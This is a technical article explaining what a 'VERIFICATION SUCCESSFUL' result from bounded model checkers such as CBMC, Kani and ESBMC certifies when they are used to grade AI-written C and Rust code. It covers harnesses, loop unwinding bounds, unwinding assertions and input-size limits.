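# What "verified up to a bound" certifies about AI-written code: loop unwinding limits and input-size bounds

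## How a bounded model checker decides that a program passes

Bounded model checking (BMC) automatically looks for errors in a program. The checker takes every execution up to a stated limit, usually on how many times each loop may repeat, and turns them into a single logical formula. It gives the formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Any solution describes an execution that goes wrong, for example by reading past the end of an array. If the solver proves that no solution exists, no execution within the limit goes wrong. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a history of one of the tools, dates the method to 1999. *ANSI-C Bounded Model Checker User Manual* (Clarke and Kroening, 2003) describes a version for C.

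A newer use of bounded model checkers is grading code that language models write. A model writes a function in C or Rust, and a grader (the person or system that runs the checks) runs a checker on it. If the output ends with the line VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL, the grader has shown something quite strong, but only for certain inputs, certain kinds of error and executions up to a certain length. That line doesn't include these limits.

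### From a function to a formula

A function runs only when something calls it, so the grader needs a harness, a small program that creates inputs, restricts them where necessary and calls the code under test. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, examined 2,005 such checks in 24 open-source C and Rust projects and found that the median harness has seven lines. Their example is a function `inc` that adds one to a 32-bit unsigned integer. The Rust harness first sets `x` to `kani::any()`, which makes `x` stand for every value the type allows. The next line, `kani::assume(x < 100)`, discards every execution in which `x` is 100 or more. The harness then calls `inc` and asserts that the result equals `x + 1`. The assertion is a property, a condition that must hold whenever an execution reaches it.

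Without the assumption, the check in this example would fail, because adding one to 4,294,967,295 overflows a 32-bit integer, which is an error in Rust. The assumption lets the check pass by limiting it to one hundred inputs out of more than four billion. That limit may be reasonable if callers never pass anything larger, but the harness contains no evidence that they don't.

An assumption that no input satisfies makes every property pass. Kolyakov and colleagues found mistakes in the properties or assumptions of 35 harnesses. One of these harnesses, in a library for x86-64 hardware, tested whether an address differed from A *or* from B, which is true of every address when A and B are different. For the case where the function should not panic (Rust's term for stopping on an error), the harness assumed that this condition was false. No input satisfied that assumption, so the proof succeeded.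 In 2003, Clarke and Kroening gave a simple test for this problem, which is to replace the property with `false` and run the checker again. If it still finds no counterexample, the assumptions have eliminated every execution.

Once the harness exists, the rest is automatic. The checker inserts further properties of its own, such as a bounds check at each array access, and replaces each loop with a limited number of copies of its body. It then gives every variable a fresh name at each assignment, so that the program's statements become equations. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, write the resulting formula in a form equivalent to this:

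ψₖ = SSA(Pₖ) ∧ (¬φ₁ ∨ ¬φ₂ ∨ … ∨ ¬φₙ)

Here k is the unwinding bound, the limit on loop copies, and Pₖ is the loop-free program that results from the copying. SSA(Pₖ), named after the static single assignment (renaming) step, is the set of equations whose solutions are exactly the executions of Pₖ that satisfy the harness's assumptions. The symbols φ₁ to φₙ are the properties, and ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The formula describes an execution within the bound that breaks at least one property.

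A solution to the formula gives a value to every variable at every step, so the checker can print it as a counterexample showing the inputs, the assignments and the failed check. If the formula has no solution, that proves that no execution of Pₖ fails a check, which is a much stronger result than a long run of tests that found no failures.

*ESBMC v7.6* (2024) gives the classical version of the formula, which describes an initial state, k steps that the program permits, and a violated property in at least one of the states along the way. Here k is the number of individual steps. Tools for C and Rust usually count loop iterations instead, because a programmer can often determine that number by reading the code.

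### Every value of an integer at once

Despite the name, a bounded model checker does not just try a selection of inputs. This is clearest for a function with no loop. *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) uses a short C function meant to compute the absolute value of a 32-bit integer `x`. It copies `x` into `y`, replaces `y` with `-x` if `x` is negative, and returns `y`.

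Their first run, with no options, ended in VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL. An earlier line of the output showed that the tool had generated zero conditions to check, because the function contained no assertions. For the second run, they switched on the check for signed overflow, and the tool inserted one property just before the negation, requiring that `x` not equal −2,147,483,648. A 32-bit signed integer can hold that number but not 2,147,483,648, which is one above its maximum. The formula then amounted to "`x` is negative, `y` is `-x`, and `x` equals −2,147,483,648". The solver found the solution in about four milliseconds, and the verdict changed to VERIFICATION FAILED.

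Only one of the 2³² possible inputs triggers this error, so a million random tests would have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting it. If the programmer changes the function to handle that value separately, the formula has no solution, and the pass covers all 2³² inputs. The unwinding bound doesn't limit this result because the function has no loop.

The same holds in principle for two unconstrained integers. Clarke and Kroening described a program that checks that at least one of two unsigned numbers is above zero and then divides by their sum. Out of 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, the checker returned 4,294,967,295 and 1, whose sum wraps round to zero. But arrays, strings and linked structures have no fixed size, so a harness often has to set a maximum length for them as well.

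### Which errors count

Graders mostly rely on generic properties, which apply to any program regardless of its purpose. Array accesses must stay within bounds. The program must not use a pointer that is null or refers to freed memory. Integer arithmetic must not overflow, and divisors must not be zero. In Rust, no execution may panic, whether through an explicit `panic!` or a call to `unwrap()` on a missing value. Only user assertions check what the function is meant to do, so a sorting routine that returns its input unsorted can pass every generic check.

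Tools differ in what they check by default. CBMC, the C checker, has run its standard checks by default only since version 6.0, according to Ubuntu Manpages' *cbmc*. These checks include signed overflow but not unsigned overflow, which the C standard defines as wrapping round. Kani, the Rust checker, treats both kinds of overflow as errors, so the same arithmetic can pass in C and fail in Rust. According to Kani's *Soundness*, the tool does not check for data races or violations of Rust's pointer aliasing rules, among other things, and it checks for uninitialised memory only if users switch on an unstable option.

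These lists matter because few people change them. In the projects that Kolyakov and colleagues studied, 96.9% of CBMC's default properties were active, compared with 52.8% of its optional ones. For Kani, all of the default properties were active and none of the optional ones were. A single property can also account for most of the violations a checker reports. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) ran a checker on 8,918 C++ programs, most of them written by three open-weight language models and the rest by people. Signed overflow accounted for 641 of the 1,103 violations in the unedited programs, so far fewer programs would have failed with that check turned off.

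### CBMC, Kani and ESBMC

CBMC is the tool described in the 2003 manual that Clarke and Kroening wrote at Carnegie Mellon University. It translates C into a GOTO program, an intermediate form in which branches and loops become conditional jumps. By default, it then reduces the formula to true-or-false variables, using 32 for a 32-bit integer, and runs a SAT solver, which is a solver for formulas of this kind.

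Kani, developed mainly by Amazon Web Services, is built on CBMC. It uses the ordinary Rust compiler for parsing and type checking but replaces the last stage to produce a GOTO program instead of machine code. CBMC then unwinds that program and builds the formula. A fault in CBMC could therefore affect a pass from either tool.

ESBMC began on the same code base, but its developers have replaced nearly all of the shared parts since its first publication in 2009, according to a survey by Dantas and colleagues. (Cordeiro, who co-wrote the survey, is also ESBMC's lead developer.) The main technical difference is that ESBMC writes its formulas for SMT solvers, which have built-in rules for integers, arrays and floating-point numbers and need not break everything down into single bits. ESBMC accepts C, C++, Python, Solidity and several other languages. Its website describes Rust support as ongoing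 work, so Kani is the usual choice for Rust.

### The possible outcomes

A run can end in four ways, and the last line of output does not always separate them.

| Outcome | What happened | What the tool typically prints |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The solver proved that the formula has no solution | VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL |
| Violation | The solver found an execution that breaks a property | VERIFICATION FAILED, with the failed check and, on request, a trace |
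| Unwinding failure | Some execution could go round a loop again after the last copy | VERIFICATION FAILED, with "unwinding assertion" among the failed checks |
| Unknown | The tool ran out of time or memory, or could not process the code | A timeout, an error message or UNDETERMINED |

The output for an unwinding failure ends with the same line as the output for a real bug. In an example from Kani's *Loops, unwinding, and bounds*, the summary is "1 of 67 failed (66 undetermined)". The one failure is the unwinding assertion, which checks that the bound was large enough. Kani reached no conclusion about the other 66 checks. Delmas and colleagues describe such a result as inconclusive beyond the given depth. A script that looks only for the word FAILED would record a defect in the code, when the actual problem is that the grader set the bound k too low.

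A successful verdict can also mean different things. A program can pass even if no execution can reach some of its checks. Kani's *Verification results* shows a successful run in which 41 of 786 checks were unreachable. ESBMC prints VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL both for a bounded pass and for a proof by induction that covers any number of iterations. In an example on ESBMC's usage page, only the line after the verdict identifies the proof as inductive.

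Unknown can be the most common result. Mahmud and colleagues ran ESBMC on 8,918 programs, with a limit of 60 seconds per program and a bound of 10. It reported success for 1,501 programs and a violation for 2,058. The other 60% received no verdict, because 3,036 ran out of time, 2,315 did not parse and 8 ended in an error. The pass rate is 17% of all programs, or 42% of those with a verdict.

Many of the parse errors had nothing to do with safety. Before the researchers edited the source files, ESBMC could not parse 5,039 of the programs, including 90% of the human-written ones. Two thirds of those failures came from one line that includes a header file incompatible with ESBMC's library models. Counting such programs as failures would have penalised the human authors for including a header that competitive programmers habitually use. Leaving them out could also bias the results, because the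 remaining programs may be easier.

By contrast, when Kolyakov and colleagues reran 2,005 checks from established projects, 97.2% finished, and none reported a property violation. The developers had presumably already adjusted their harnesses until they ran, which nobody has done for a function that a model has just written.

### Why graders of AI-written code use it

Bounded model checking is attractive mainly because nobody has to write a proof. Deductive verifiers such as Verus and Creusot can prove much richer properties of Rust code, but they require a lot of annotation, and most generated code has no specification. A bounded checker can start with a harness of a few lines and the generic properties.

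The other advantage of bounded checking is that when a check fails, it produces a counterexample, a concrete input that a grader can try on the compiled program. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Model Checking* that a failed deductive proof typically supplies no such input. They chose bounded checking for BMC-Agent, a system in which language models write the specifications and a bounded checker tests the code against them. BMC-Agent analysed 600 functions in VibeOS, an operating system of about 15,000 lines of C that its author wrote with substantial AI help. It reported 43 candidate bugs, and manual review confirmed 21 of them. If the checker succeeds without having checked any conditions, BMC-Agent records the result as inconclusive.

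Only about half of the candidates held up, even after several rounds of filtering, which illustrates that a counterexample is relative to the harness. Sun and colleagues give the example of `read_u32`, a helper adapted from VibeOS that reads four bytes from a pointer. BMC-Agent first assumed only that the pointer was not null, and the checker found a non-null pointer with fewer than four readable bytes behind it. The out-of-bounds read was real, but none of the callers in the example could supply such a pointer. BMC-Agent tightened the assumption to require four readable bytes, and the function passed. An outside caller could still pass it a shorter buffer. Whether the fault would then be in the function or the caller depends on which inputs the function is supposed to handle, and the grader decides that, knowingly or not, when writing the assumption.

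## Loop unwinding and the unwinding assertion

A loop may repeat any number of times, but a formula has a fixed length, so the checker first unwinds each loop into a fixed number of copies of its body. The C function below, slightly changed from DePaul University's *CBMC Algorithm* course slides, counts up from `x` to `y` and stores the number of iterations in `z`.

```c
void test(int x, int y) {
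  int i = x, z = 0;
  assume(x < y);
  while (i < y) {
    z = z + 1;
    i = i + 1;
  }
  assert(z > 0);
}
```

With three copies, the loop becomes three nested `if` statements:

```c
  if (i < y) {
    z = z + 1; i = i + 1;        // copy 1
    if (i < y) {
      z = z + 1; i = i + 1;      // copy 2
      if (i < y) {
        z = z + 1; i = i + 1;    // copy 3
        /* what goes here? */
      }
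    }
  }
  assert(z > 0);
```

An execution that needs fewer iterations fails one of the `if` tests and skips the remaining copies. *Understanding Loop Unwinding*, in CBMC's CPROVER Manual, states that the two programs are equivalent for executions that need no more iterations than there are copies. But if `y` is at least four more than `x`, the original loop starts a fourth iteration, and the rewritten program has no copy for it. The meaning of a pass depends on what the checker puts in place of the comment.

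### Three ways to end the copies

The checker can insert an unwinding assertion, `assert(!(i < y))`, which states that the loop has ended. The solver treats it like any other property and looks for an execution that violates it. If it finds one, such as the execution with `x = 0` and `y = 4`, verification fails and the output identifies the loop. If no execution violates the assertion, three copies were enough for every execution the harness allows, and a successful verification covers all of them from start to finish. When the harness also limits the input size, that success is an input-bounded proof.

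The checker can instead insert an assumption that the loop has ended, `assume(!(i < y))`. This discards any execution that needs a fourth iteration, without reporting a failed check. As Clarke and Kroening noted, an assumption does not affect assertions that come before it, so the solver still checks the first three iterations of that execution, but nothing after them. A success under these conditions, called a truncated pass, means that no execution breaks a property in the three copies of the loop body, and that no execution that leaves the loop within three iterations breaks one afterwards.

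The last possibility is to insert nothing, which CBMC does if the user sets `--partial-loops`. Execution then continues past the copies as if the loop had ended. With `x = 0` and `y = 4`, the original program leaves the loop with `i` equal to 4, but the rewritten one does so with `i` equal to 3. The checker may therefore report a spurious counterexample, one that the original program cannot produce.

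The difference is easy to see in the formula. Let φ be a check after the loop, and let u mean "the loop has ended by the last copy". Besides the equations that describe the program, the solver tries to satisfy:

- ¬φ ∨ ¬u, with an unwinding assertion
- ¬φ ∧ u, with an assumption
- ¬φ, with nothing

The table shows the result for three different assertions at the end of `test`, each with three copies of the loop.

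| Final assertion | In the real program | Unwinding assertion | Assumption | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i == y` | Always true | Bound too small | Pass | Violation (spurious) |
| `z <= 3` | False if `y` is 4 or more above `x` | Bound too small | Pass | Pass |
| `z > 0` | False if `z` overflows | Bound too small | Pass | Pass |

The original assertion, `z > 0`, can fail because `x` and `y` can be over four billion apart, and a 32-bit signed integer can only hold values up to about half that. After 2,147,483,647 iterations, the next addition overflows, and on most machines `z` becomes negative.

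With the assumption, all three assertions pass, although two of them can fail in the real program. Inserting nothing does even worse here, because those two still pass and the one that always holds fails. The unwinding assertion gives the same result in every row, so it doesn't show whether the final assertion is true, but its result can't be mistaken for a pass.

Partial loops can still help find bugs. The CPROVER Manual gives the example of a loop with 10,000 iterations that does not affect the code after it. With `--partial-loops`, the checker can reach that code after a few copies of the loop body. The manual adds that users can combine the option with unwinding assertions. If a counterexample then contains no violated unwinding assertion, the low bound did not cause it. A pass with partial loops still leaves the later iterations unchecked, so for grading it is no better than a truncated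 pass.

### A bug in the second iteration

Clarke and Kroening's 2003 manual contains a program that shows how much these settings matter. It repeatedly tries to take a lock, which it represents by a variable `LOCK` that starts at 0. The function `lock()` may succeed or fail, and the checker considers both. When it succeeds, it asserts that `LOCK` is 0, sets it to 1 and returns 1. The function `unlock()` asserts that `LOCK` is 1 and sets it back to 0. The main loop, without its comments, is:

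```c
while (times > 0) {
  if (lock())
    got_lock++;
  if (got_lock != 0)
    unlock();
  got_lock--;
  times--;
}
```

The variable `got_lock` starts at 0. The program never gives `times` a value, so the checker allows any integer.

The program mistakenly subtracts one from `got_lock` even when it did not get the lock. This causes no assertion failure in the first iteration. If `lock()` succeeds, `got_lock` rises to 1, the program unlocks, and `got_lock` returns to 0. If `lock()` fails, `got_lock` is still 0, so the program skips `unlock()` but still subtracts one. Because `got_lock` is unsigned, its value wraps round to 4,294,967,295. If `lock()` fails again in the second iteration, `got_lock` is not zero, so the program calls `unlock()` without holding the lock, and the assertion in `unlock()` fails.

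Clarke and Kroening reported that with unwinding assertions turned off, the tool finds no bug at a bound of 1 but finds one at a bound of 2. If the assertions are turned on, the tool stops and reports that the bound is too small. No practical bound would be large enough, because `times` can be as high as 2,147,483,647.

The pass with a bound of 1 is correct for that bound, since nothing can fail in the first iteration. But a grader who recorded it as "no errors found" would accept a program that breaks after two failed attempts to take a lock. CBMC's *Property checking* gives a simpler example, a loop that asserts `false` whenever its counter `i` is above 9. With `--unwind 10` and no unwinding assertions, CBMC reports SUCCESS for that assertion, although it fails on the eleventh iteration.

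### When every execution exceeds the bound

In both of those examples, some executions finish within the bound. A truncated pass means much less if none do. Suppose a loop always runs 10,000 times, the bound is 10, and the checker assumes that the loop has ended by then. Then u is false in every execution, so ¬φ ∧ u has no solution, whatever φ is, and every check after the loop passes. In the CPROVER Manual's example, even `assert(0)`, which fails whenever an execution reaches it, passes when placed after such a loop.

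This can easily happen with ordinary code. For example, a checksum function may use a loop to fill a table of 256 entries before it reads any input. With a bound of 10 and no unwinding assertions, the checker examines only the start of that loop, so the function could read far past the end of its input and still pass.

Setting a bound can itself cause this problem. Without one, CBMC keeps unwinding a loop until it can simplify the loop condition to false, which it can usually do if the number of iterations is constant. The `--unwind` option applies to every loop in the program, including those that CBMC would have unwound completely on its own.

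A grader can detect the problem by placing `assert(false)` after the loop, the test that Clarke and Kroening recommended for contradictory assumptions. If that assertion passes, no execution in the formula reaches it. In Kani, the UNREACHABLE label on assertions, overflow checks and array index checks can reveal the same problem, although the final line can still report success. Kani's `kani::cover` macro checks whether any execution reaches a given line in a given state.

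### Defaults in CBMC, Kani and ESBMC

CBMC's default for unwinding assertions has changed at least twice. In 2003, CBMC inserted them unless the user turned them off. Later they were off by default, with instructions in the documentation to request them every time. According to the changelog, version 6.0 turned them back on by default and added a `--no-unwinding-assertions` flag. It also applied the new default to `goto-instrument`, a companion tool that transforms GOTO programs, and JBMC, the version for Java.

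The command `cbmc --unwind 10 loop.c` could therefore pass with truncated loops in version 5 and fail an unwinding assertion in version 6 on the same code. The CPROVER Manual's page on unwinding, last modified in February 2026, still describes the assertions as optional. Graders can avoid the confusion by always including `--unwinding-assertions`. According to Debian's manual page for CBMC, version 6 ignores this flag if the check is already on, but gives it priority over `--no-unwinding-assertions` if the command contains both.

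CBMC prints a warning if the user sets a bound without unwinding assertions or turns on partial loops, as another page of the CPROVER Manual explains. The warning is separate from the verdict, so a script that reads only the last line will miss it.

By default, Kani tries to unwind every loop completely, and for some programs it never finishes. The usual remedy, described in Kani's *Attributes*, is to write `#[kani::unwind(n)]` above the harness, which turns off automatic unwinding and sets a limit of n for all loops. The command-line option `--default-unwind n` sets a limit for every harness that doesn't have its own, and `--unwind n` overrides the limit for one named harness.

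Kani inserts unwinding assertions by default. When one fails, the tool prints a tip suggesting that the user raise the limit or disable the assertions. Raising the limit may lead to a result that covers every admitted execution, while a pass obtained by disabling the assertions covers only executions within the limit. According to Kani's page on soundness, results are sound only if all unwinding assertions pass.

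ESBMC's *Usage* shows a program that takes an arbitrary unsigned integer `x`, counts it down to zero and asserts that `x` is zero, which is true for every starting value. But with `--unwind 3` and no other option, ESBMC reports a failed unwinding assertion and gives a counterexample in which `x` starts at 3,170,305. The page describes no flags for the other two ways of ending an unwound loop, so a grader should check the tool's built-in help for the flags a given version accepts.

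| Tool | How to set the bound | Default after the last copy | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC in 2003 | `--unwind`, `--unwindset` | Assertion | `--no-unwinding-assertions` |
| CBMC just before 6.0 | `--unwind`, `--unwindset` | Assumption | `--unwinding-assertions` or `--partial-loops` |
| CBMC 6.0 and later | `--unwind`, `--unwindset` | Assertion | `--no-unwinding-assertions` or `--partial-loops` |
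| Kani | `#[kani::unwind(n)]`, `--default-unwind`, `--unwind` | Assertion | Disable unwinding assertions |
| ESBMC | `--unwind` | Assertion | See the tool's help |

A very low default bound is harmless as long as unwinding assertions are on. The CBMC starter kit, a template for setting up proofs, uses a bound of 1, and Kani's tutorial suggests the same value as a project-wide default. Almost any harness with a loop then fails at first, so its author has to choose a bound. With the assertions off, many of these harnesses would pass.

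### Counting iterations

In the nested `if` statements above, three copies are enough for three iterations, but the tools count differently. According to CBMC's *What is loop unwinding?*, the number after `--unwind` is how many times the program tests the loop condition. A loop that runs its body 100 times needs a bound of 101, because it tests the condition once more to end the loop. Kani follows the same rule, so a loop over a vector of three elements needs a bound of 4. For a function that computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit integers, Delmas and colleagues put the worst case at 93 iterations and set the bound to 94. With a different integer type, they would have had to work out a new bound.

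With a bound of k, the formula still contains the body of iteration k, so the checker can find an error inside it. For example, the equations CBMC prints for a small loop with `--unwind 2` include two passes through the body. But an execution that completes iteration k violates the unwinding assertion even if the loop was about to end, because the formula doesn't test the loop condition again.

An off-by-one mistake in the bound does little harm when unwinding assertions are on, because the run fails and the grader raises the bound. If they are off, the run may pass even though the checker skips everything after the loop for the longest inputs.

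Some harness authors use one constant, `LENGTH`, for both the input limit and the unwinding bound. They assume that the input is strictly shorter than `LENGTH`, so the largest possible input needs exactly `LENGTH` tests of the loop condition, which matches the bound.

The rule that a loop's bound must be one more than its maximum number of iterations has exceptions. `goto-instrument` accepts the same options as CBMC but counts passes through the loop body, so the same number allows one more iteration. The 2003 version of CBMC seems to have counted this way too. A bound of 5 was enough for Clarke and Kroening's binary search over 16 elements, which takes at most five iterations, whereas the rule in the current documentation would require 6. According to Kani's tutorial, loops with `break` or `continue` sometimes need a bound two or three higher than expected.

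### Separate bounds and recursion

A single unwinding limit often doesn't suit every loop in a program. In CBMC, `--show-loops` lists the loops by name, such as `main.0` and `main.1`, and `--unwindset main.0:10` sets the limit for one of them. A failed unwinding assertion includes the loop's name, so a grader can raise only that loop's limit. Using the highest necessary limit for every loop gives the same coverage but usually takes longer.

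Kani can pass the same option on to CBMC. Kani's *Working with CBMC* lists three loops for a short function that fills the start of a buffer with zeros. The programmer wrote only one, another is in Rust's standard library, and Kani generated the third to initialise an array of ten bytes. The loop names contain internal compiler labels that are likely to change between versions, so a grading script that relies on them may stop working after an update.

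Recursive functions need a bound for the same reason. The checker copies the function's body into each call up to the limit, then inserts an unwinding assertion that fails if some execution would make another call. A bound large enough for every visible loop can therefore still be too small for a recursive function. ESBMC also unwinds backward `goto` statements this way, since they can form a loop without `while` or `for`.

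### Why other checks become undetermined

When an unwinding assertion fails in Kani, the other checks usually change to UNDETERMINED. For example, correct code that loops over a three-element vector produces the summary "1 of 187 failed (186 undetermined)" with a bound of 3. With a bound of 4, no check fails.

The same kind of summary can hide a real bug. The run with 66 undetermined checks, described earlier, comes from Kani's tutorial. It uses the function that fills the start of a buffer with zeros, but with a mistake that makes it write one element too many. The buffer has ten elements, and the bound in that run is 1. With a bound of 10, the unwinding assertion still fails. With a bound of 11, it passes, and Kani finds the write past the end of the buffer. (The faulty loop does start an eleventh iteration, but it panics there, so no execution needs a bound of 12.)

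With the lower bounds, the solver found no violation of the array check, but it had checked only the first part of the longer executions. Reporting SUCCESS would have been wrong, as the run with a bound of 11 showed, and reporting FAILURE would have been wrong for the vector example. Kani therefore gives no verdict on these checks until the bound is large enough. Before version 6, CBMC reported SUCCESS for such checks by default, because it did not test whether the bound was large enough.

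### What a passing unwinding assertion proves

If every unwinding assertion passes, no execution that the harness allows exceeds the bound on any loop. Delmas and colleagues say that at this point the loop-free program covers all reachable paths. The other checks in the run then apply to whole executions, not only to their beginnings.

A passing assertion also proves that the loop ends on those inputs. For the binary search, Clarke and Kroening's tool proved that the loop runs for at most five iterations on any array of 16 integers and any search value. The CPROVER Manual describes this limit as a high-level worst-case execution time, although it is measured in iterations, not seconds.

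Empty infinite loops are an exception. By default, CBMC replaces `while(1){}` with `assume(0)`, which discards every execution that reaches it, so a function that hangs in such a loop can pass. Embedded code often uses these loops to halt the device after an error. The flag `--no-self-loops-to-assumptions` turns off the replacement.

Other options can cut executions short. CBMC's `--depth` limits the number of instructions on each path, regardless of loops, and `--symex-complexity-limit` makes the tool abandon paths that become too complicated. If a grader uses either one, a pass may not cover every execution, even if no unwinding assertion failed.

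A passing unwinding assertion covers only the inputs that the harness allows. A loop that tests its condition at most 11 times on any array of up to ten elements may run much longer, or forever, on an array of eleven. The assertion also passes if no execution reaches the loop, for example because the harness's assumptions contradict each other. Placing `assert(false)` inside the loop body reveals this.

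## Limits on the size of the input

A grader can make an unwinding assertion pass by raising the bound or by excluding long inputs from the harness. Code that loops over an array or string usually needs both, because no practical bound is large enough for inputs of every length. According to CBMC's quick-start guide, users may have to restrict inputs to a bounded size, and a pass then gives assurance about all inputs within that size.

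Such a pass is an input-bounded proof, a successful verdict in which every unwinding assertion holds, so the checker has covered all executions on inputs up to the size limit. If N is the limit and A stands for everything else the harness assumes, the proof establishes that:

for every input x with size(x) ≤ N and A(x), no execution on x violates a property

The unwinding bound k does not appear in this statement. k had to be large enough for the longest loop on an input of size N, but raising it further adds nothing because every execution on inputs within that size has already been checked. The proof can be extended only by increasing N.

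An input-bounded proof with N = 10 covers every byte array with ten or fewer elements. There are about 10²⁴ of these, but they can still be a small share of the possible inputs, since there are 255 times as many arrays with exactly eleven elements.

### The procedure in Kani's tutorial

Kani's tutorial on loops recommends limiting the size of the problem, guessing an unwinding bound, and raising that bound until the unwinding failure disappears. If the run then takes too long, the user lowers the size limit. The tutorial's example is the function described earlier, which fills the start of a buffer with zeros, or returns immediately if the requested length exceeds the buffer's length. The harness sets a constant, `LIMIT`, to 10, creates a buffer of that size, and calls the function with a requested length that can take any value up to `LIMIT`.

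Raising the unwinding bound or lowering `LIMIT` can turn an inconclusive run into a pass, and the final line of output is the same either way. Raising the bound increases coverage by letting the checker follow the same inputs further, while lowering `LIMIT` reduces coverage by removing inputs.

Sometimes a lower limit is still enough to find a bug. The tutorial's bug, a write one element past the end of the buffer, would appear even with a `LIMIT` of 1, because it happens whenever the requested length equals the buffer's length.

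The harness's buffer always has exactly ten elements, so a pass doesn't cover shorter buffers either, including an empty one. The assumption also excludes every request longer than the buffer, so no execution takes the early return in the length check. If a programmer fixed the loop but deleted that check, the harness would still pass, although the function would then panic on any oversized request. The assumption isn't needed to limit the loop, because the length check already does that.

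### Copying n bytes into an 8-byte buffer

The C function below copies `n` bytes into an eight-byte buffer without checking `n`. It is safe for `n` up to 8 and overflows when `n` is 9 or more.

```c
void copy8(const char *src, size_t n) {
  char dst[8];
  for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
    dst[i] = src[i];
}
```

Suppose the harness leaves `n` unconstrained unless stated otherwise, and always gives `src` at least `n` readable bytes, so that only the write can go wrong. Four runs of CBMC on this function give three different outcomes:

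| Run | Allowed `n` | `--unwind` | Unwinding assertions | Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0 to 4 | 5 | On | Pass | Input-bounded proof: no overflow for `n` up to 4 |
| (b) | Any | 5 | Off | Pass | Truncated pass: no overflow in the first five writes |
| (c) | Any | 5 | On | Unwinding failure | Some `n` needs a larger bound |
| (d) | Any | 10 | On or off | Violation | The ninth write goes past the end of `dst` |

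Runs (a) and (b) both report success on a function that has a buffer overflow. In run (a), the unwinding assertion holds because the harness excludes every `n` above 4. It would also hold if `dst` had four bytes instead of eight, or if callers regularly passed an `n` of 1,000. In run (b), the harness allows values above 4, but the checker discards their executions after the fifth write. Both runs complete only the executions with `n` from 0 to 4.

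A reader can find the limit in the harness for run (a), where it is an assumption, but not in the harness for run (b), where it follows from the bound and the missing unwinding assertions.

Run (c) does not show whether the function is safe. CBMC's *Loop unwinding* describes a similar pair of runs on a correct program, which creates an array of unconstrained length, sets every element to zero and asserts that each one is zero. With `--unwind 11`, this program passes without unwinding assertions and fails with them, just as the unsafe program does.

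CBMC counts tests of the loop condition, so a bound of 5 is exactly enough for the four writes in run (a). A bound of 10 allows nine complete iterations, including the faulty write. A bound of 9 should also reveal the overflow, because the formula already contains the ninth write.

If the harness limited `n` to 8 and used an unwinding bound of 9, the function would still pass. If it limited `n` to 9 and used a bound of 10, the function would fail. No unwinding bound can expose the failure at `n` = 9 while the harness limits `n` to 8.

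Whether a limit of 8 is a weakness depends on the function's specification. If the documentation requires callers to pass at most 8, the run covers every permitted input and nothing remains to prove about `copy8` itself. A limit of 4 would leave out half of the permitted positive lengths. The harness alone doesn't show whether a limit is high enough, so a grader has to compare it with the specification.

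### Where size limits hide

Truncated loops seem to be uncommon in established projects. Kolyakov and colleagues found that all 24 projects they studied use unwinding assertions. The limits that matter in these projects are mostly in the harnesses, 63% of which restrict their inputs with at least one explicit precondition. Some preconditions don't limit size, and a harness with no preconditions can still limit size through the data it creates.

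An assumption on length is the easiest limit to spot, but the number may be in another file. In CBMC's example, the harness uses a `LENGTH` constant that the build configuration sets to 100, so someone who reads only the harness can't tell that the longest input has 99 elements.

A helper function can also hide the size limit. Chong, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow*, describe proofs for AWS C Common, a library of basic C data structures from Amazon Web Services. Their example harness assumes that the list is valid (`aws_array_list_is_valid`) and that its size is limited (`aws_array_list_is_bounded`). The function does require a valid list, and the developers also put that requirement in the library's source code as a precondition that the ordinary tests check. The size limit appears only in the harness, so the function's published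 conditions allow larger lists than the proof covers. Chong and colleagues advise bounding data structures if necessary "so that the proof terminates".

An assumption can also limit combinations of sizes. The *QueueGenericCreate harness* checks a function that creates a queue in FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices. The harness assumes that either the queue length or the item size equals a fixed constant. According to a comment, this allows CBMC "to run in a reasonable amount of time". Each quantity can take any value while the other is fixed, but CBMC checks no execution in which both differ from their constants. If both are 32-bit numbers, the assumption admits about one pair in two billion.

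In Rust, the type of an input often forces a limit on its size. Kani's *Arbitrary Trait* explains that `kani::any()` works only for types whose every possible value Kani can represent. That excludes `Vec`, Rust's growable array. Harness authors can instead use a fixed-size array, as the tutorial does, or an experimental feature for bounded values. With that feature, `kani::bounded_any::<_, 16>()` produces a vector with at most 16 elements.

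Kani's *Bounded Non-deterministic variables* shows that a wrong function can pass verification under such a limit. The harness reverses a vector twice and asserts that the result equals the original. It passes for both a correct function and a deliberately wrong one that behaves differently from index 16 onwards. Only vectors with at least 17 elements reach the wrong branch. The feature currently allows only one limit per type, so a structure with several bounded fields has to use the same limit for all of them.

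Tools that generate harnesses can also limit input size. `goto-harness`, which comes with CBMC, creates a harness for a given C function, which is convenient for code that a model has just written. According to the CProver manual's *Goto Harness* page, it gives the function arrays of one or two elements by default. It handles C strings the same way, and the last element must be the terminating zero, so the longest string is a single character. The page includes a successful run on a string function with these defaults and `--unwind 10`, and the output doesn't show how short the strings were.

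For linked structures, `goto-harness` limits how many pointers the checker can follow. Debian's *goto-harness* manual page gives the default maximum depth as 2. At that depth, the tool sets all remaining pointers to null. In a linked-list example from the CProver manual, the user raises this limit to 4 and runs CBMC with `--unwind 20`. All three unwinding assertions pass because no list has more than four elements. A grader who saw only the CBMC command might think the run covered lists of nearly twenty elements. The example also sets the minimum length to one, so the run never checks an empty list.

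Small inputs can still reveal real errors. A function on the same page tests whether one string is a prefix of another, but its loop uses the wrong length and reads past the end of the prefix. The default arrays are large enough to expose this, for instance with a one-character prefix and a two-character string. The list example also fails because the code doesn't initialise the last element of one list.

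JBMC, the Java version of CBMC, also has a default maximum length for input arrays, listed in the CProver manual as `--max-nondet-array-length`. Some harnesses fix an input completely. Kolyakov and colleagues found 124 harnesses that covered less than half of the code they could reach, and attributed the low coverage in 63 of them to fixed inputs or configurations that left other paths unexplored.

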